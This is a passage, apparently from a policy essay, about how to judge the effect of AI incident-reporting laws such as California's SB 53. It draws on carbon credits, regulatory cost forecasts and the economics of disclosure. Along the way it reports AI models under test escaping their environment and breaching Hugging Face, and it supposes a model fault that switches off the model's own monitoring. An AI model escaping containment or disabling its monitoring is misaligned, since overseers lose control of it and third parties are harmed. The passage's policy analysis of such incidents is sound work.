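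Weak checking was part of the reason. Yeo (2015), in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*, explains that host countries approved their own projects. Russia removed the safeguards at three of the four plants in the study and never applied them at the fourth. Issuing credits for cuts that hadn't happened did little to threaten its Kyoto target, because the collapse of Soviet industry had already brought its emissions well below it. A country with a demanding target has to make up for each such credit with a real cut somewhere else. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, judged that about three-quarters of the scheme's credits probably didn't represent additional reductions. But as Yeo reports, they rated 97% of Germany's credits as high quality. Baselines seem to be more reliable when whoever approves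 them also has to make up for the mistakes.

Errors in individual baselines can also cancel out. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* covers research on similar plants in the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), the sister scheme for developing countries. Some plants had raised production during the years used to set their baselines and so earned too many credits. Others earned too few, and the combined error may have been close to zero. That would be good enough for a regulator who only needs the total, but not for one who has to decide which firms to reward or punish.

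A regulator can also get baselines badly wrong when no firm acts as blatantly as Lincoln did. The CDM was meant to give credits only to wind farms that developers would not have built without them. A developer had to show that the farm's expected rate of return was below a benchmark without the credits and above it with them. A national ministry, an accredited outside evaluator and the scheme's executive board each reviewed the application. *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) examined how well this worked in India, using data on 1,346 wind farms built between 1992 and 2013, of which 476 had registered for credits.

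The researchers couldn't observe what developers would have done without the credits, so they looked for pairs of wind farms that opened in the same state and year, one with credits and one without. If the farm with credits was bigger, on a windier site and closer to a grid connection, its developer very likely didn't need them, since someone else had found a worse project worth building without them. For example, a 91.8 MW farm at Jangi, in Gujarat, received credits in 2011. Ten miles away, a developer completed a 7.5 MW farm without them, on a less windy site three miles farther from the nearest substation.

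This test identified 257 of the 476 farms, and those 257 accounted for 52% of the credits. The true share is probably higher, because a farm with no worse neighbor might also have gone ahead without credits. A hidden advantage of the farms without credits could in principle explain the pattern, but Calel and colleagues calculate that it would have to correlate almost perfectly with the scheme's decisions. They estimate the resulting increase in global emissions at 28 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, assuming the polluters who bought the credits used them to emit more.

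They also found that handing out the credits by lottery would have wasted fewer of them. They attribute this partly to the Indian authorities, which favored the projects that would contribute most to national development goals. Those tended to be large farms in good locations, which were also the most profitable without help. A government that rewarded AI labs for the most impressive safety programs could make the same mistake, because the labs with the best programs may have needed the least encouragement.

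The AI reporting laws don't pay labs for beating a baseline, so a lab has no reason to cut its testing just before a law takes effect, the way Lincoln turned down its generator. It would have a reason if a government gave labs credit for improvement. If labs agreed to slow down by some percentage of what they had intended to do, a lab would also have a reason to inflate its plans, since more ambitious plans would let it go faster.

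### Forecasts of what a rule will cost

While legislators are still debating a rule, they can try to observe what firms do without it, but they have to guess what firms would do under it. Companies often forecast high costs, but the record gives some reason to doubt those forecasts.

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared regulators' cost forecasts for 28 rules with later estimates of the actual cost. The forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for only 3. In the paper's 1999 draft, which covers 25 rules, a forecast counted as accurate if the later figure was within 25% of it or within the forecast's own margin of error. Most of the later figures in that draft came from academics or independent analysts.

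The total combines two different errors. The two main US agencies in the sample, which regulate the environment and workplace safety, were often accurate in forecasting the cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution. When these forecasts were wrong, they were too low about as often as too high. The agencies did worse at predicting how much change their rules would cause, partly because they got the baseline wrong and partly because some firms didn't comply.

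Suppose an agency expects a rule to remove 50,000 tons of pollution at $1,000 a ton, or $50 million in total. If the factories were going to remove 30,000 of those tons anyway, the rule accounts for only the other 20,000, at a cost of $20 million. Something like this happened with a US limit on cotton dust in textile mills. The forecast missed how much of the dust would disappear because the mills were modernizing. So if an AI safety law turns out to be cheap to follow, that may be because it requires little that the labs weren't already doing.

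The 1999 draft also gives an example of an industry forecast, which was much further off than these regulators' forecasts. Before 1990, when the US required power plants to cut sulfur dioxide, industry estimates of the cost ran as high as $1,500 a ton. By early 1999, permits to emit a ton were trading for about $150.

A forecast that turns out too high isn't necessarily dishonest. Harrington and colleagues point out that industry protests delay rules, and companies use the delay to find cheaper ways to comply. The chemical that replaced ozone-destroying CFCs in most new American car air conditioners from 1991 had no commercial production method in 1986. If the ban had taken effect immediately, its cost would probably have been closer to the early forecasts. Harrington and colleagues also found that forecasts of unit cost were consistently too high for rules that use economic incentives, such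 as tradable permits, which reward a firm for every additional ton of pollution it removes.

Firms don't always have reason to exaggerate their costs. The draft cites a 1977 result by the economist Kwerel. Firms gain by understating their costs if a regulator will use their estimates to set a pollution fee, because low costs suggest that a low fee is enough. They gain by overstating their costs if the regulator will use the estimates to decide how many pollution permits to issue, because higher estimates lead to more permits. Kwerel showed that a suitable combination of fees and permits removes both incentives. A firm may also understate the cost of a rule that would hurt its competitors more. The chemical company du Pont may have welcomed limits on CFCs partly because it held patents on promising substitutes.

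Regulators are not much better at predicting how firms will comply. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) reviewed studies of 13 major US environmental rules and found that, for nearly 70% of the rules, firms complied in substantially different ways than regulators had predicted. Much of the evidence comes from power plants, for which detailed data are available, so forecasts for less familiar industries could well be worse.

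### OpenAI and California's SB 53

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, is an example of both a forecast and a change of mind. In August 2025, while the legislature was considering the bill, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom. The letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), warned against creating an AI version of California's environmental review law, which had made housing much harder to build. OpenAI argued that inconsistent state rules could leave California behind other states or even other countries, and would benefit Chinese companies because they were unlikely to obey US state laws.

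Newsom signed SB 53 that September. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers had weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them. This makes predictions about the stricter version almost impossible to test. If AI companies stay in California, an opponent can say they stayed because the law was mild. In general, the more seriously legislators take a warning about a bill, the less likely they are to find out whether the warning was right.

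In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, such as getting past another organization's security and exposing its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development. It was the first major lab to ask for changes to the law.

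OpenAI may have had less public-spirited reasons. Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed for *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), suggested that a large company like OpenAI may already have the systems and resources to absorb the costs, while competitors may not. OpenAI had said that its new safeguards cost a substantial amount and delayed its research. Since it had already paid for them, it would lose relatively little if the law required them.

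This is a fair reason to suspect OpenAI's motives, but it is a weak argument against the amendment. A rule changes behavior only at firms that don't already do what it requires, and the burden falls on those same firms. In the earlier example, the six-week minimum adds four weeks of testing at the two-week lab and none at the ten-week lab. That would be true even though the ten-week lab might support the law for selfish reasons. To judge the amendment, California would have to weigh the added safety at OpenAI's rivals against the burden on them. SB 53's framework requirement applies only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, which limits the burden on small ones.

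Callander raises a more worrying possibility about new industries in general, which is that early entrants lobby for standards that favor their own technical approach. A duty to detect serious incidents by any reliable method wouldn't favor OpenAI, but a duty to use the particular monitoring system it had built might, because a rival with a different and equally safe design would have to copy OpenAI's system or pay for two.

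In September, OpenAI supported four more California bills and asked Congress for mandatory national rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. It also promised to work for international agreement on when and how AI development should slow or stop. This looks like a real change of position on state laws, although OpenAI had already argued in its 2025 letter for keeping California in line with federal standards. Neither position is much evidence of what OpenAI would have done without SB 53.

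At least one of SB 53's main requirements was already common practice among the largest labs. The law makes large developers publish a safety framework, but Anthropic and OpenAI had first done so in 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2024. The requirement could still matter later by stopping a lab from withdrawing its framework altogether, but it doesn't stop a lab from weakening it. For example, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training in February 2026, when the law was already in force.

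The Hugging Face breach shows how easily a government could give a reporting law too much credit. As Constantin notes, no disclosure rule covered the breach, and OpenAI revealed it anyway. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. If California's law had covered these incidents, the state would have received three reports, and an official counting them could have credited the law with bringing the incidents to light. But all three companies would have disclosed them without the law, though perhaps in less detail or to a different audience.

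### Safety frameworks as conditional promises

A safety framework is the closest thing to a written record of what a lab would have done without the rule, because the lab promises safeguards in it before knowing how expensive they will be. A regulator can read in it what the lab intends to do about a model that doesn't exist yet, which she couldn't learn from an incident report.

How much a regulator learns from a firm's safety commitments depends on the conditions attached to them. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the risks had changed, and it had to announce any adjustment publicly. Constantin reports that by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules because of the escapes. Anthropic also pointed to its rivals when it dropped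 its pause commitment.

Suppose that Pelham and a competitor both have a clause like this, and that a third lab has no framework at all. As long as the third lab is careful, the other two keep their safeguards. If it releases a dangerous model without safeguards, both may relax theirs without breaking their promises. So the official can't predict what Pelham will do from its framework alone. She also has to predict what the least careful lab will do, and she probably knows least about that lab. Still, she learns more from a clause that states this condition than from an unconditional promise that the lab would abandon under pressure.

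California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking the framework that the developer wrote. This could encourage labs to write vaguer frameworks. If Pelham promises six weeks of testing and expects to fall short on one release in five, it can expect fines averaging up to $200,000 per release. If it instead promises to test "for an appropriate period", it can expect to pay nothing, because that promise is almost impossible to break. These sums are tiny for a company worth billions, so fear of a lawsuit and bad publicity probably matters more than the fine.

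Enforcement could also encourage a careful lab to make more precise commitments. If there is no penalty for breaking a promise to test for six weeks, customers and regulators have little reason to believe it. A penalty makes the promise more believable, which helps a lab that was going to test for six weeks anyway. Frameworks would probably then differ more from one another, as labs made precise commitments where they are easy to keep and vague ones where they aren't. A law can limit the vagueness by specifying what a framework must contain, but then legislators have to know which commitments matter.

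Researchers could begin to test this by comparing frameworks from before and after SB 53 took effect in January 2026, for example by counting the deadlines and numerical limits in each. But labs had other reasons to revise their frameworks that year, including the escapes and competition from rivals, so a vaguer framework might have nothing to do with the law.

### How to find out

Researchers usually estimate what would have happened without a law by looking at similar firms it doesn't cover. Suppose labs under a new law increase their testing from two weeks to six, while comparable labs outside it go from two to five. The law then probably added about one week, and the other three would have come anyway. This only works if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law.

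When a law starts at different times in different places, the places still without it can show what firms would have done otherwise. Several governments now have AI reporting laws, but this comparison is difficult for AI labs because a lab typically trains one model and sells it everywhere. If California requires longer testing, customers in New York also get the model that was tested longer. Staggered start dates are more useful for measuring things that can differ by place, such as how soon each government learns about an incident.

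Another option is to compare companies just above a law's size threshold with companies just below it. Few AI developers have revenue close to SB 53's threshold of $500 million, so the law allows few such comparisons. Calel and colleagues looked for similar cutoffs in carbon offset schemes but knew of no successful study that used one, so they compared pairs of wind farms instead. A similar approach could give a rough check on AI labs. If a lab that no law covers tests a less capable model for six weeks on a smaller budget, a richer lab covered by the law would probably have done the same without it. This inference is weaker for labs than for wind farms, because wind farm developers mostly want profit, while labs differ in how much they care about safety.

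A regulator could also choose at random which labs have to comply first. But there are only 20 ways to choose three labs out of six. Even if the rule had no effect, there would be a one in 20 chance that the three chosen labs all tested for longer than the other three. Randomizing over individual models, or over which test results an inspector checks, would produce more data.

Regulators can sometimes estimate what a firm would have done without a rule or payment by looking at what it did when the rule or payment didn't apply. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that plants in developing countries produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't earn credits for destroying it. A regulator could make a similar comparison whenever a duty starts, lapses or applies only to some models. For the period before a duty starts, she should use records that predate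 any talk of the rule, since a lab that expects her to use them can do what Lincoln did. Dated test logs would work if labs keep them. Fraas and colleagues recommend choosing the outcomes, data and methods for an evaluation when a rule is adopted, because a thorough evaluation is hard to do later without such a plan.

Companies could also put their predictions on record. A lab that says a bill would drive it out of California could state beforehand which teams would leave and by when. It could still exaggerate, but legislators could check the forecast later and give the lab's next one less weight if it was wrong.

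A binding commitment fixes the baseline, so the official doesn't have to estimate it. If Pelham signs a contract to test every model for four weeks, with a penalty large enough to deter a breach, then a later law that requires six weeks adds two weeks at Pelham. Before the legislature acts, OpenAI could bind itself to the monitoring it asked California to require. The drawback is the ratchet effect, in which a lab that expects its commitments to become the minimum in the next law has a reason to commit to less.

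## The case that mandatory reporting narrows the gap

Few labs have made binding commitments of that kind. Most proposals for AI reporting would give governments facts already in the labs' files, which is a simpler aim than establishing what labs would do in hypothetical situations. Supporters argue that without those facts, officials can't tell which risks are real, so they can't choose sensibly between strict rules, light rules and no new rules.

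### From voluntary promises to "trust but verify"

The current laws follow proposals that researchers made in 2024. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out one of the fullest. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, where two of the co-authors also worked. Under the plan, a lab would tell only the government how it trains its models and what it is about to train. It would tell the government, other labs and outside experts about test results, dangerous capabilities, safeguards and incidents, including near misses. A lab would receive information only if it contributed some, which gives each lab a reason to take part.

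Public records at the time left much of this out. The AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports, but only of tangible harm from models already in use, so it wouldn't have included an escape like the one in Pelham's April log. Kolt and colleagues expected mandatory reporting to help labs learn from one another's failures and help officials notice new dangers sooner. They also thought a duty to report safety test results could discourage labs from rushing, because outsiders could check what the labs said about their own models.

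Another idea from 2024 was a government clearinghouse for reports of dangerous capabilities, loosely modeled on the way security researchers report software flaws. If a lab found that its model could break into the software that runs power grids, the clearinghouse would pass the evidence to the agencies and companies able to fix that software, giving them as much time as possible before the public found out. President Biden had already ordered labs to report safety test results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the order is no longer in force.

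California went further. In September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their response, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Labs would publish more about their models and safety practices, and whistleblowers and outside evaluators would help check what they published. Another system would collect reports of harm after release, since even perfect safety policies can't prevent every bad outcome. Existing agencies might already have the power to act on these reports.

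*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment on how to put SB 53 into practice, explains that a government that regulates AI too early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. The law leaves the labs to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and gives government bodies a role in verifying what the labs claim.

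Reporting is also cheap for the government, because it relies on the people who already have the information to send it in. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues point out in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a 2025 conference paper, that licensing and auditing need staff and technical systems from the start. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, the federal government's main technical body for AI safety, had a budget of $10 million, while Anthropic had a $4 billion investment from Amazon alone. Gailmard and colleagues would start with a legal duty to report only narrowly defined, severe events and leave lesser harms to voluntary reports. They warn that a broad or vague duty could discourage people from taking part or overwhelm officials with poor data.

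These works agree partly because they share authors. Singer was a lead writer of *Trust but Verify* and of the California report, which Gailmard and Spence also helped write. Still, the works make fairly modest claims. Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a first step and want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### When silence gives a firm away

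Labs already publish a lot voluntarily, and a classic argument in economics suggests that they would publish everything. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument in 1981 about sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods.

Suppose five labs have tested whether their models can break into a hardened server, and the models succeeded in 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 of ten attempts. Each lab must either publish its true result or stay silent. The regulator assumes that each silent lab has the average score of all the silent labs. If nobody publishes, that average is 5, so the labs that scored 1 and 3 publish to show that their models are safer. The average among the other three is now 7, so the lab that scored 5 publishes as well. That raises the average to 8, and the lab that scored 7 publishes. Only the lab with the most dangerous model is still silent, so the regulator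 correctly assumes that it scored 9. Economists call this unraveling.

Unraveling stops early if the regulator can't be sure that a silent lab has anything to hide. Suppose there are five more labs that haven't run the test, and the regulator expects their models to score 5 on average. The labs that scored 1, 3 and 5 still publish. The expected average among the silent labs is then just under 6, so the labs that scored 7 and 9 do better by saying nothing. The official in the Pelham example can't infer anything from Pelham's silence about its new model, because she doesn't know the model exists.

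AI labs also don't meet two of the argument's other assumptions, that publishing costs nothing and that everyone agrees on which results are good. For example, a high score on a hacking test may alarm a regulator but attract an investor. Even a regulator who draws the right conclusion from a lab's silence may be unable to act on it, because a state usually can't restrict a company just for publishing nothing.

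A law can close part of this gap. If every lab has to run the test and report the score, a lab that doesn't report is breaking the law. If every lab also has to state whether it has had a serious incident, a lab that hides one has to tell a specific lie, which a whistleblower or a later investigation could expose.

### Warnings that rivals can read

Competition can keep a lab quiet even about a danger it would like others to fix. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab with solid evidence that its AI system is dangerous. If the lab warns the public, defenders can protect themselves, but a rival also learns that the lab is probably ahead, because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects. The rival may then speed up its own research. A lab with a valuable lead has the most to lose, so it has the strongest reason to stay silent.

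In Ding's numerical example, 70% of the labs with dangerous findings are advanced, and the rival gains by speeding up only if the lab it is chasing is at least 60% likely to be advanced. If the rival sped up after every warning, so many advanced labs would stay silent that speeding up would no longer be worthwhile. It therefore speeds up after 61% of warnings, and at that rate only 18% of advanced labs and 28% of the others publish their dangerous findings.

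Ding then adds a confidential channel that lets a lab warn defenders without the rival knowing. A confidential warning gives two-thirds as much protection as a public one because it reaches fewer defenders. The first two rows of the table give Ding's results, and the last two apply the same numbers to a legal duty that every lab obeys.

| How labs report | Share of dangerous findings reported | Chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning | Change in the chance of an accident, in percentage points |
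|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntarily, in public only | 21% | 61% | −0.02 |
| Voluntarily, in public or in confidence | 32% | 8% | −0.16 |
| By law, in public | 100% | 100% | +0.20 |
| By law, in confidence | 100% | No public warnings | −0.40 |

So in the model, mandatory reporting helps only if the reports stay confidential. A duty to publish every dangerous finding would be worse than no reporting, because the rival would speed up every time. Rewarding labs for public warnings can also make accidents more likely. With a large enough reward, a third of advanced labs and half of the others issue warnings, but the rival always speeds up. If a lab gains nothing from a warning except a lower risk of accident, it warns only when the warning makes everyone safer on balance.

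Ding chose these numbers for illustration, so the table shows the direction of each effect but not its size. The last two rows also assume that labs would run the same tests under a legal duty, which they might not. Ding cites some evidence that labs react to news of a rival's progress. OpenAI has said that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. But those rumors weren't a safety warning, and Ding accepts that public records can't show whether Anthropic's April 2026 warning about Mythos changed OpenAI's plans. Labs also tend to publish capability scores alongside their warnings, and when they do, a rival doesn't need to infer much from the warning.

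Kolt and colleagues propose sharing evidence of dangerous capabilities with every participating lab. Judging by the model, this plan has a problem, because those labs are the rivals most able to act on the evidence. It would probably be safer to send such evidence only to the government and whoever can fix the weakness, and to share safeguards and lessons from incidents more widely.

### The cryptography findings

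Confidential reporting can work well when labs choose it. In a recent case, Anthropic and OpenAI were testing unreleased models when they separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on December 5, the companies wrote that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

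Three days earlier, US agencies had announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. But the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to newer encryption. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's cyber agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had planned to move to newer encryption in several years, now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

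Defenders therefore got a head start, and the companies did not publicly name the weak algorithms. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, had openly described two less dangerous attacks, which affected no system in use. Publishing the harmless results and reporting the dangerous ones in confidence seems about right, but the company itself decided which results were harmless.

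The companies also decided when to report. They are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so nobody outside the companies and the government can check whether they reported "promptly". Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One source dated Anthropic's pause to October. If that's right, the NSA probably knew of at least some of the risk about two months before the public did. Google paused its work in November but did not sign the joint statement. Outsiders can't tell whether it had found nothing or found something and told only the government.

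This case is also easier than most. The weaknesses had always existed, so the labs weren't to blame for them, and finding them made the labs' models look impressive. The labs also depend on the same cryptography as everyone else, and in Ding's model, a lab that would itself suffer from an accident has its own reason to warn others. A lab whose safeguards have failed may have no such reason, and its report would be embarrassing. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach is better evidence that a lab will volunteer bad news about itself, although Hugging Face, as the victim, might have exposed the breach anyway.

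The NSA may now make this voluntary practice mandatory. According to Geo News, it is considering a rule giving it the first look at any significant code-breaking result, as well as security clearances for people who do sensitive work of this kind. Under a first-look rule, labs could no longer choose whether to report what they find. But a lab that finds a similar weakness next year will know that Anthropic has apparently already lost nearly two months of research because of the labs' openness.

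### Making it cheaper to confess

A reporting duty works only if a lab expects to lose less by obeying it than by hiding what happened. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed how a law can achieve this in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Suppose a firm has broken a rule, the regulator has a 10% chance of discovering it, and the fine is 100. A firm that stays silent will pay 10 on average, so it will report itself if the fine for self-reporting is below 10.

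Firms still have nearly as much reason to obey the rule if the reduced fine is only slightly below 10, because breaking it costs them almost as much on average as before. The regulator also has fewer inspections to make. Suppose 200 firms are subject to the rule and 50 break it. To give each firm a 10% chance of an inspection, she has to make 20 visits. If the 50 report themselves, she needs only 15 visits to give the other 150 the same chance. She has to keep making those visits even though she expects to find nothing, because firms would stop reporting if they thought nobody was checking.

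Like the payments in Baron and Myerson's scheme, the reduced fine rewards the firm for telling the truth, but it costs the government no money. It works for hidden facts that a regulator could later discover, such as Pelham's April escape, but not for what a firm would have done in different circumstances.

The fine may be the smallest part of what reporting costs an AI lab. If Pelham expects a report on the escape to cost it 30 in delays and bad publicity, it will stay silent even if the state charges no fine for reporting. To change that decision, the state would have to raise the fine for concealment above 300 or the chance of discovery above 30%. Under California's $1 million maximum, a lab with a 10% chance of being found out expects to pay at most $100,000 for hiding an incident. The rest of the "trust but verify" package is therefore important, because whistleblowers and outside evaluators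 raise the chance of discovery and confidentiality lowers the cost of reporting.

### What reports show together

Even a lab that hides nothing sees only its own incidents. Suppose a rare fault makes models switch off their own monitoring, and each of six labs has a 40% chance of seeing it in a given year. If the chances are independent, there is a 95% chance that at least one lab sees it and a 77% chance that at least two do. A lab that sees the fault once may attribute it to bad luck, but an official with reports from two labs has reason to suspect a common cause and can ask the other four to search their logs.

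This gain gives even a government that trusts every lab a reason to collect reports, but it depends on the labs describing similar events in similar terms. The escapes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed within days of one another suggest that labs have some of the same problems, although the public could compare those escapes without a reporting law.

### Mines that had to tell their investors

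Some of the best evidence that mandatory disclosure can change firms' behavior comes from American mines. In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. Congress then required mine owners that file reports with the US financial regulator to include their mines' safety records. The records were already public on a government website, so the law only made them more visible to investors.

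Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared mines whose owners had to disclose safety records in their financial reports with mines whose owners didn't. They estimate that the requirement reduced safety citations by 11% and injuries by 13%. It also reduced labor productivity by about 0.9%, which suggests that the mines changed how they worked. Mines report their own injuries and could have hidden some, but government inspectors issue the citations, so underreporting by mines can't explain the drop in citations. The researchers also found signs that stock market pressure was part of the reason for the improvement.

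The researchers could compare the two groups because the government already had the same records for every mine, including those the new law didn't cover. This is a good argument for collecting comparable records from as many AI labs as possible before anyone needs them to judge a later rule.

But inspectors already had the records that the mine law publicized, and the improvement came from the publicity. The study is therefore evidence that disclosure can make firms more careful, not that a firm will reveal facts only it knows. The confidential reports that do best in Ding's model would also not create pressure from investors. A government could get some of both benefits by keeping evidence of dangerous capabilities confidential and publishing safety lapses, such as a week of unread alerts at Pelham. Publishing these lapses would embarrass a lab without telling its rivals much about how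 advanced its models are.

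## The case that reporting moves the problem elsewhere

Fear of embarrassment can make a lab more careful, but it can also discourage the lab from looking for problems. If Pelham has to publish the fact that nobody read its alerts for a week, it has a reason to read them, but also a reason not to check whether anyone did. The broader worry is that reporting duties change what firms look for, how much they report and how they word it, so a government may gain some information while losing sight of something else.

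### Tests a lab would rather not run

Suppose Pelham is about to release a model that has a 20% chance of being dangerous in a way only a test would reveal. Releasing a dangerous model would cost Pelham $40 million in lawsuits and lost customers. Fixing it quietly before release would cost $30 million, and the test costs $1 million. If Pelham tests, its expected cost is $7 million, which is $1 million for the test plus a 20% chance of paying $30 million. If it doesn't test, its expected cost is $8 million, from a 20% chance of losing $40 million, so it chooses to test.

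Now the state orders labs to report every danger they find, and each report costs Pelham another 20 in delays and bad publicity. A dangerous result now costs 50, which raises the average cost of testing to 11. Not testing still costs 8, so Pelham stops testing. The state receives no reports, and one model in five is released with a danger that Pelham would have fixed without the law. Any reporting cost above 5 would have the same effect.

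Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model a general version of this problem. Each firm can pay to learn how much harm its product does, and customers can't see whether it has. Without a duty to disclose, firms publish good results and withhold bad ones. Customers distrust a silent firm a little, but only a little, because it may never have tested. A duty to disclose makes testing less attractive for two reasons. Firms can no longer hide bad results, and customers no longer suspect an untested firm of hiding one, so it gains less by testing to clear its name.

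Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society. A duty leads to better use of what firms know, but firms know less under it. Polinsky and Shavell expect firms to test too little under a duty, since a firm usually captures only part of the benefit of testing (exactly half, if demand for the product follows a straight line). Firms in their model can't repair a dangerous product. A lab often can, so if it skips a test, the public may miss out on a repair as well as a warning.

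An older result is more favorable to mandatory disclosure. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) found that sellers who may stay silent investigate too much, because some of what they learn has no value to society, and that requiring them to disclose is desirable. But in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) show that this requirement is no longer ideal when the seller knows more than the buyer even before investigating. A lab that has trained a model and used it for weeks is in that position.

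Labs would run many of these tests anyway. A company that sells a coding model wants to know how well it finds security flaws. A reporting duty is more likely to discourage tests with no commercial use, such as whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. Experience in the chemical industry also hints that duties don't stop all testing. US law requires chemical companies to hand over their studies of toxic substances. When the Environmental Protection Agency waived penalties for five years, companies sent in 11,000 studies that they had failed to disclose, as Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004) report in *Seeking Truth for Power*. But nobody can count how many studies the duty discouraged.

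### Making labs test

An obvious remedy is to make testing compulsory. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if a government could perfectly regulate how much firms investigate, it should also make them disclose what they find. But their argument assumes perfect regulation. Suppose Pelham can also run a weak test, which costs 0.1 and finds only one danger in ten. The table gives Pelham's expected cost for each choice.

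| Rule | Thorough test | Weak test | No test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duties | 7 | 7.9 | 8 |
| Duty to report dangers | 11 | 8.3 | 8 |
| Duty to test and to report dangers | 11 | 8.3 | Illegal |

Pelham chooses the option with the lowest figure in each row. With both duties in force, it runs the weak test, because it loses 50 if it finds a danger and only 40 if it misses one. 98% of the time, it will then truthfully report that it tested the model and found nothing. That report should lower the official's estimate of the probability of danger only from 20% to about 18%, but she may well find it more reassuring than that. The testing mandate has moved Pelham's discretion from whether it tests to how hard it tests, which is a hidden action.

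Even a law that describes a test in detail always leaves something out. Polinsky and Shavell mention that US bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one or for how long the cables last. Mattress makers must test how a mattress withstands a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic. With AI, the right test also changes from one model to the next. A law that named the hacking benchmark OpenAI had to supplement for Astra would have required the wrong test.

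A regulator can instead make it more expensive for a lab not to know whether its model is dangerous. If the law raised Pelham's loss from releasing a dangerous model from 40 to more than 55, the thorough test would be its cheapest option even with the duty to report. Strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, could do this. In Polinsky and Shavell's model it removes the problem, since customers who expect full compensation don't care what a firm discloses. But it only works for harm that a lab can afford to pay for. A duty to report incidents also helps, because Pelham pays the 20 anyway if an untested model later causes an incident. If that happened to more than three-quarters of its dangerous models, testing would again be cheaper.

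### Routine and anonymous reports

The other approach is to reduce what a lab loses by reporting bad news. If every lab files every quarter, rather than only when it finds a danger, the act of filing no longer signals a danger, and Pelham bears the cost of filing whether or not it tests. Suppose a routine filing costs 2 and a dangerous result in it costs only 4 more. Testing then costs Pelham 9.8 and not testing costs 10, so it goes back to the thorough test. But if the state's response to a dangerous result still leads to delays and publicity that cost Pelham 20, quarterly filing doesn't help.

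A periodic report can also include a line for tests that the lab did not run. If skipping a test led to follow-up questions that cost Pelham more than 3, skipping it would cost more than testing thoroughly. Pelham would then have reason to run the weak test and write "tested", so labs should also have to report how many specialists worked on each test and for how long. Lying about this is riskier than choosing a weak test, because the answer could be proved false with payroll records and computer logs. Regulators already collect routine reports in other industries. Coglianese and colleagues describe how the Environmental Protection Agency uses companies' regular reports on chemical production to decide which risks to look at first.

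Labs could also report through an intermediary that pools their reports and removes the names. If suspicion for a dangerous result fell equally on every lab in the pool, Pelham would bear 3.3 of the 20 in a pool of six, which is low enough for it to keep testing, but 6.7 in a pool of three, which is too high. So few companies work at the frontier of AI that a pool may be too small, and people who follow them closely might guess which one had filed. The official also can't order Pelham to fix a model if she doesn't know the report is about Pelham. Pooling is better suited to faults that several labs may share than to a warning about one model.

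### Reports sent in self-defense

A lab can also protect itself by reporting too much. The best-studied case is banking. Since 1996, US banks have had to file a report on any activity they consider suspicious. They can be fined heavily for missing something, as AmSouth Bank was when it paid $50 million, but they aren't fined for reporting an innocent customer.

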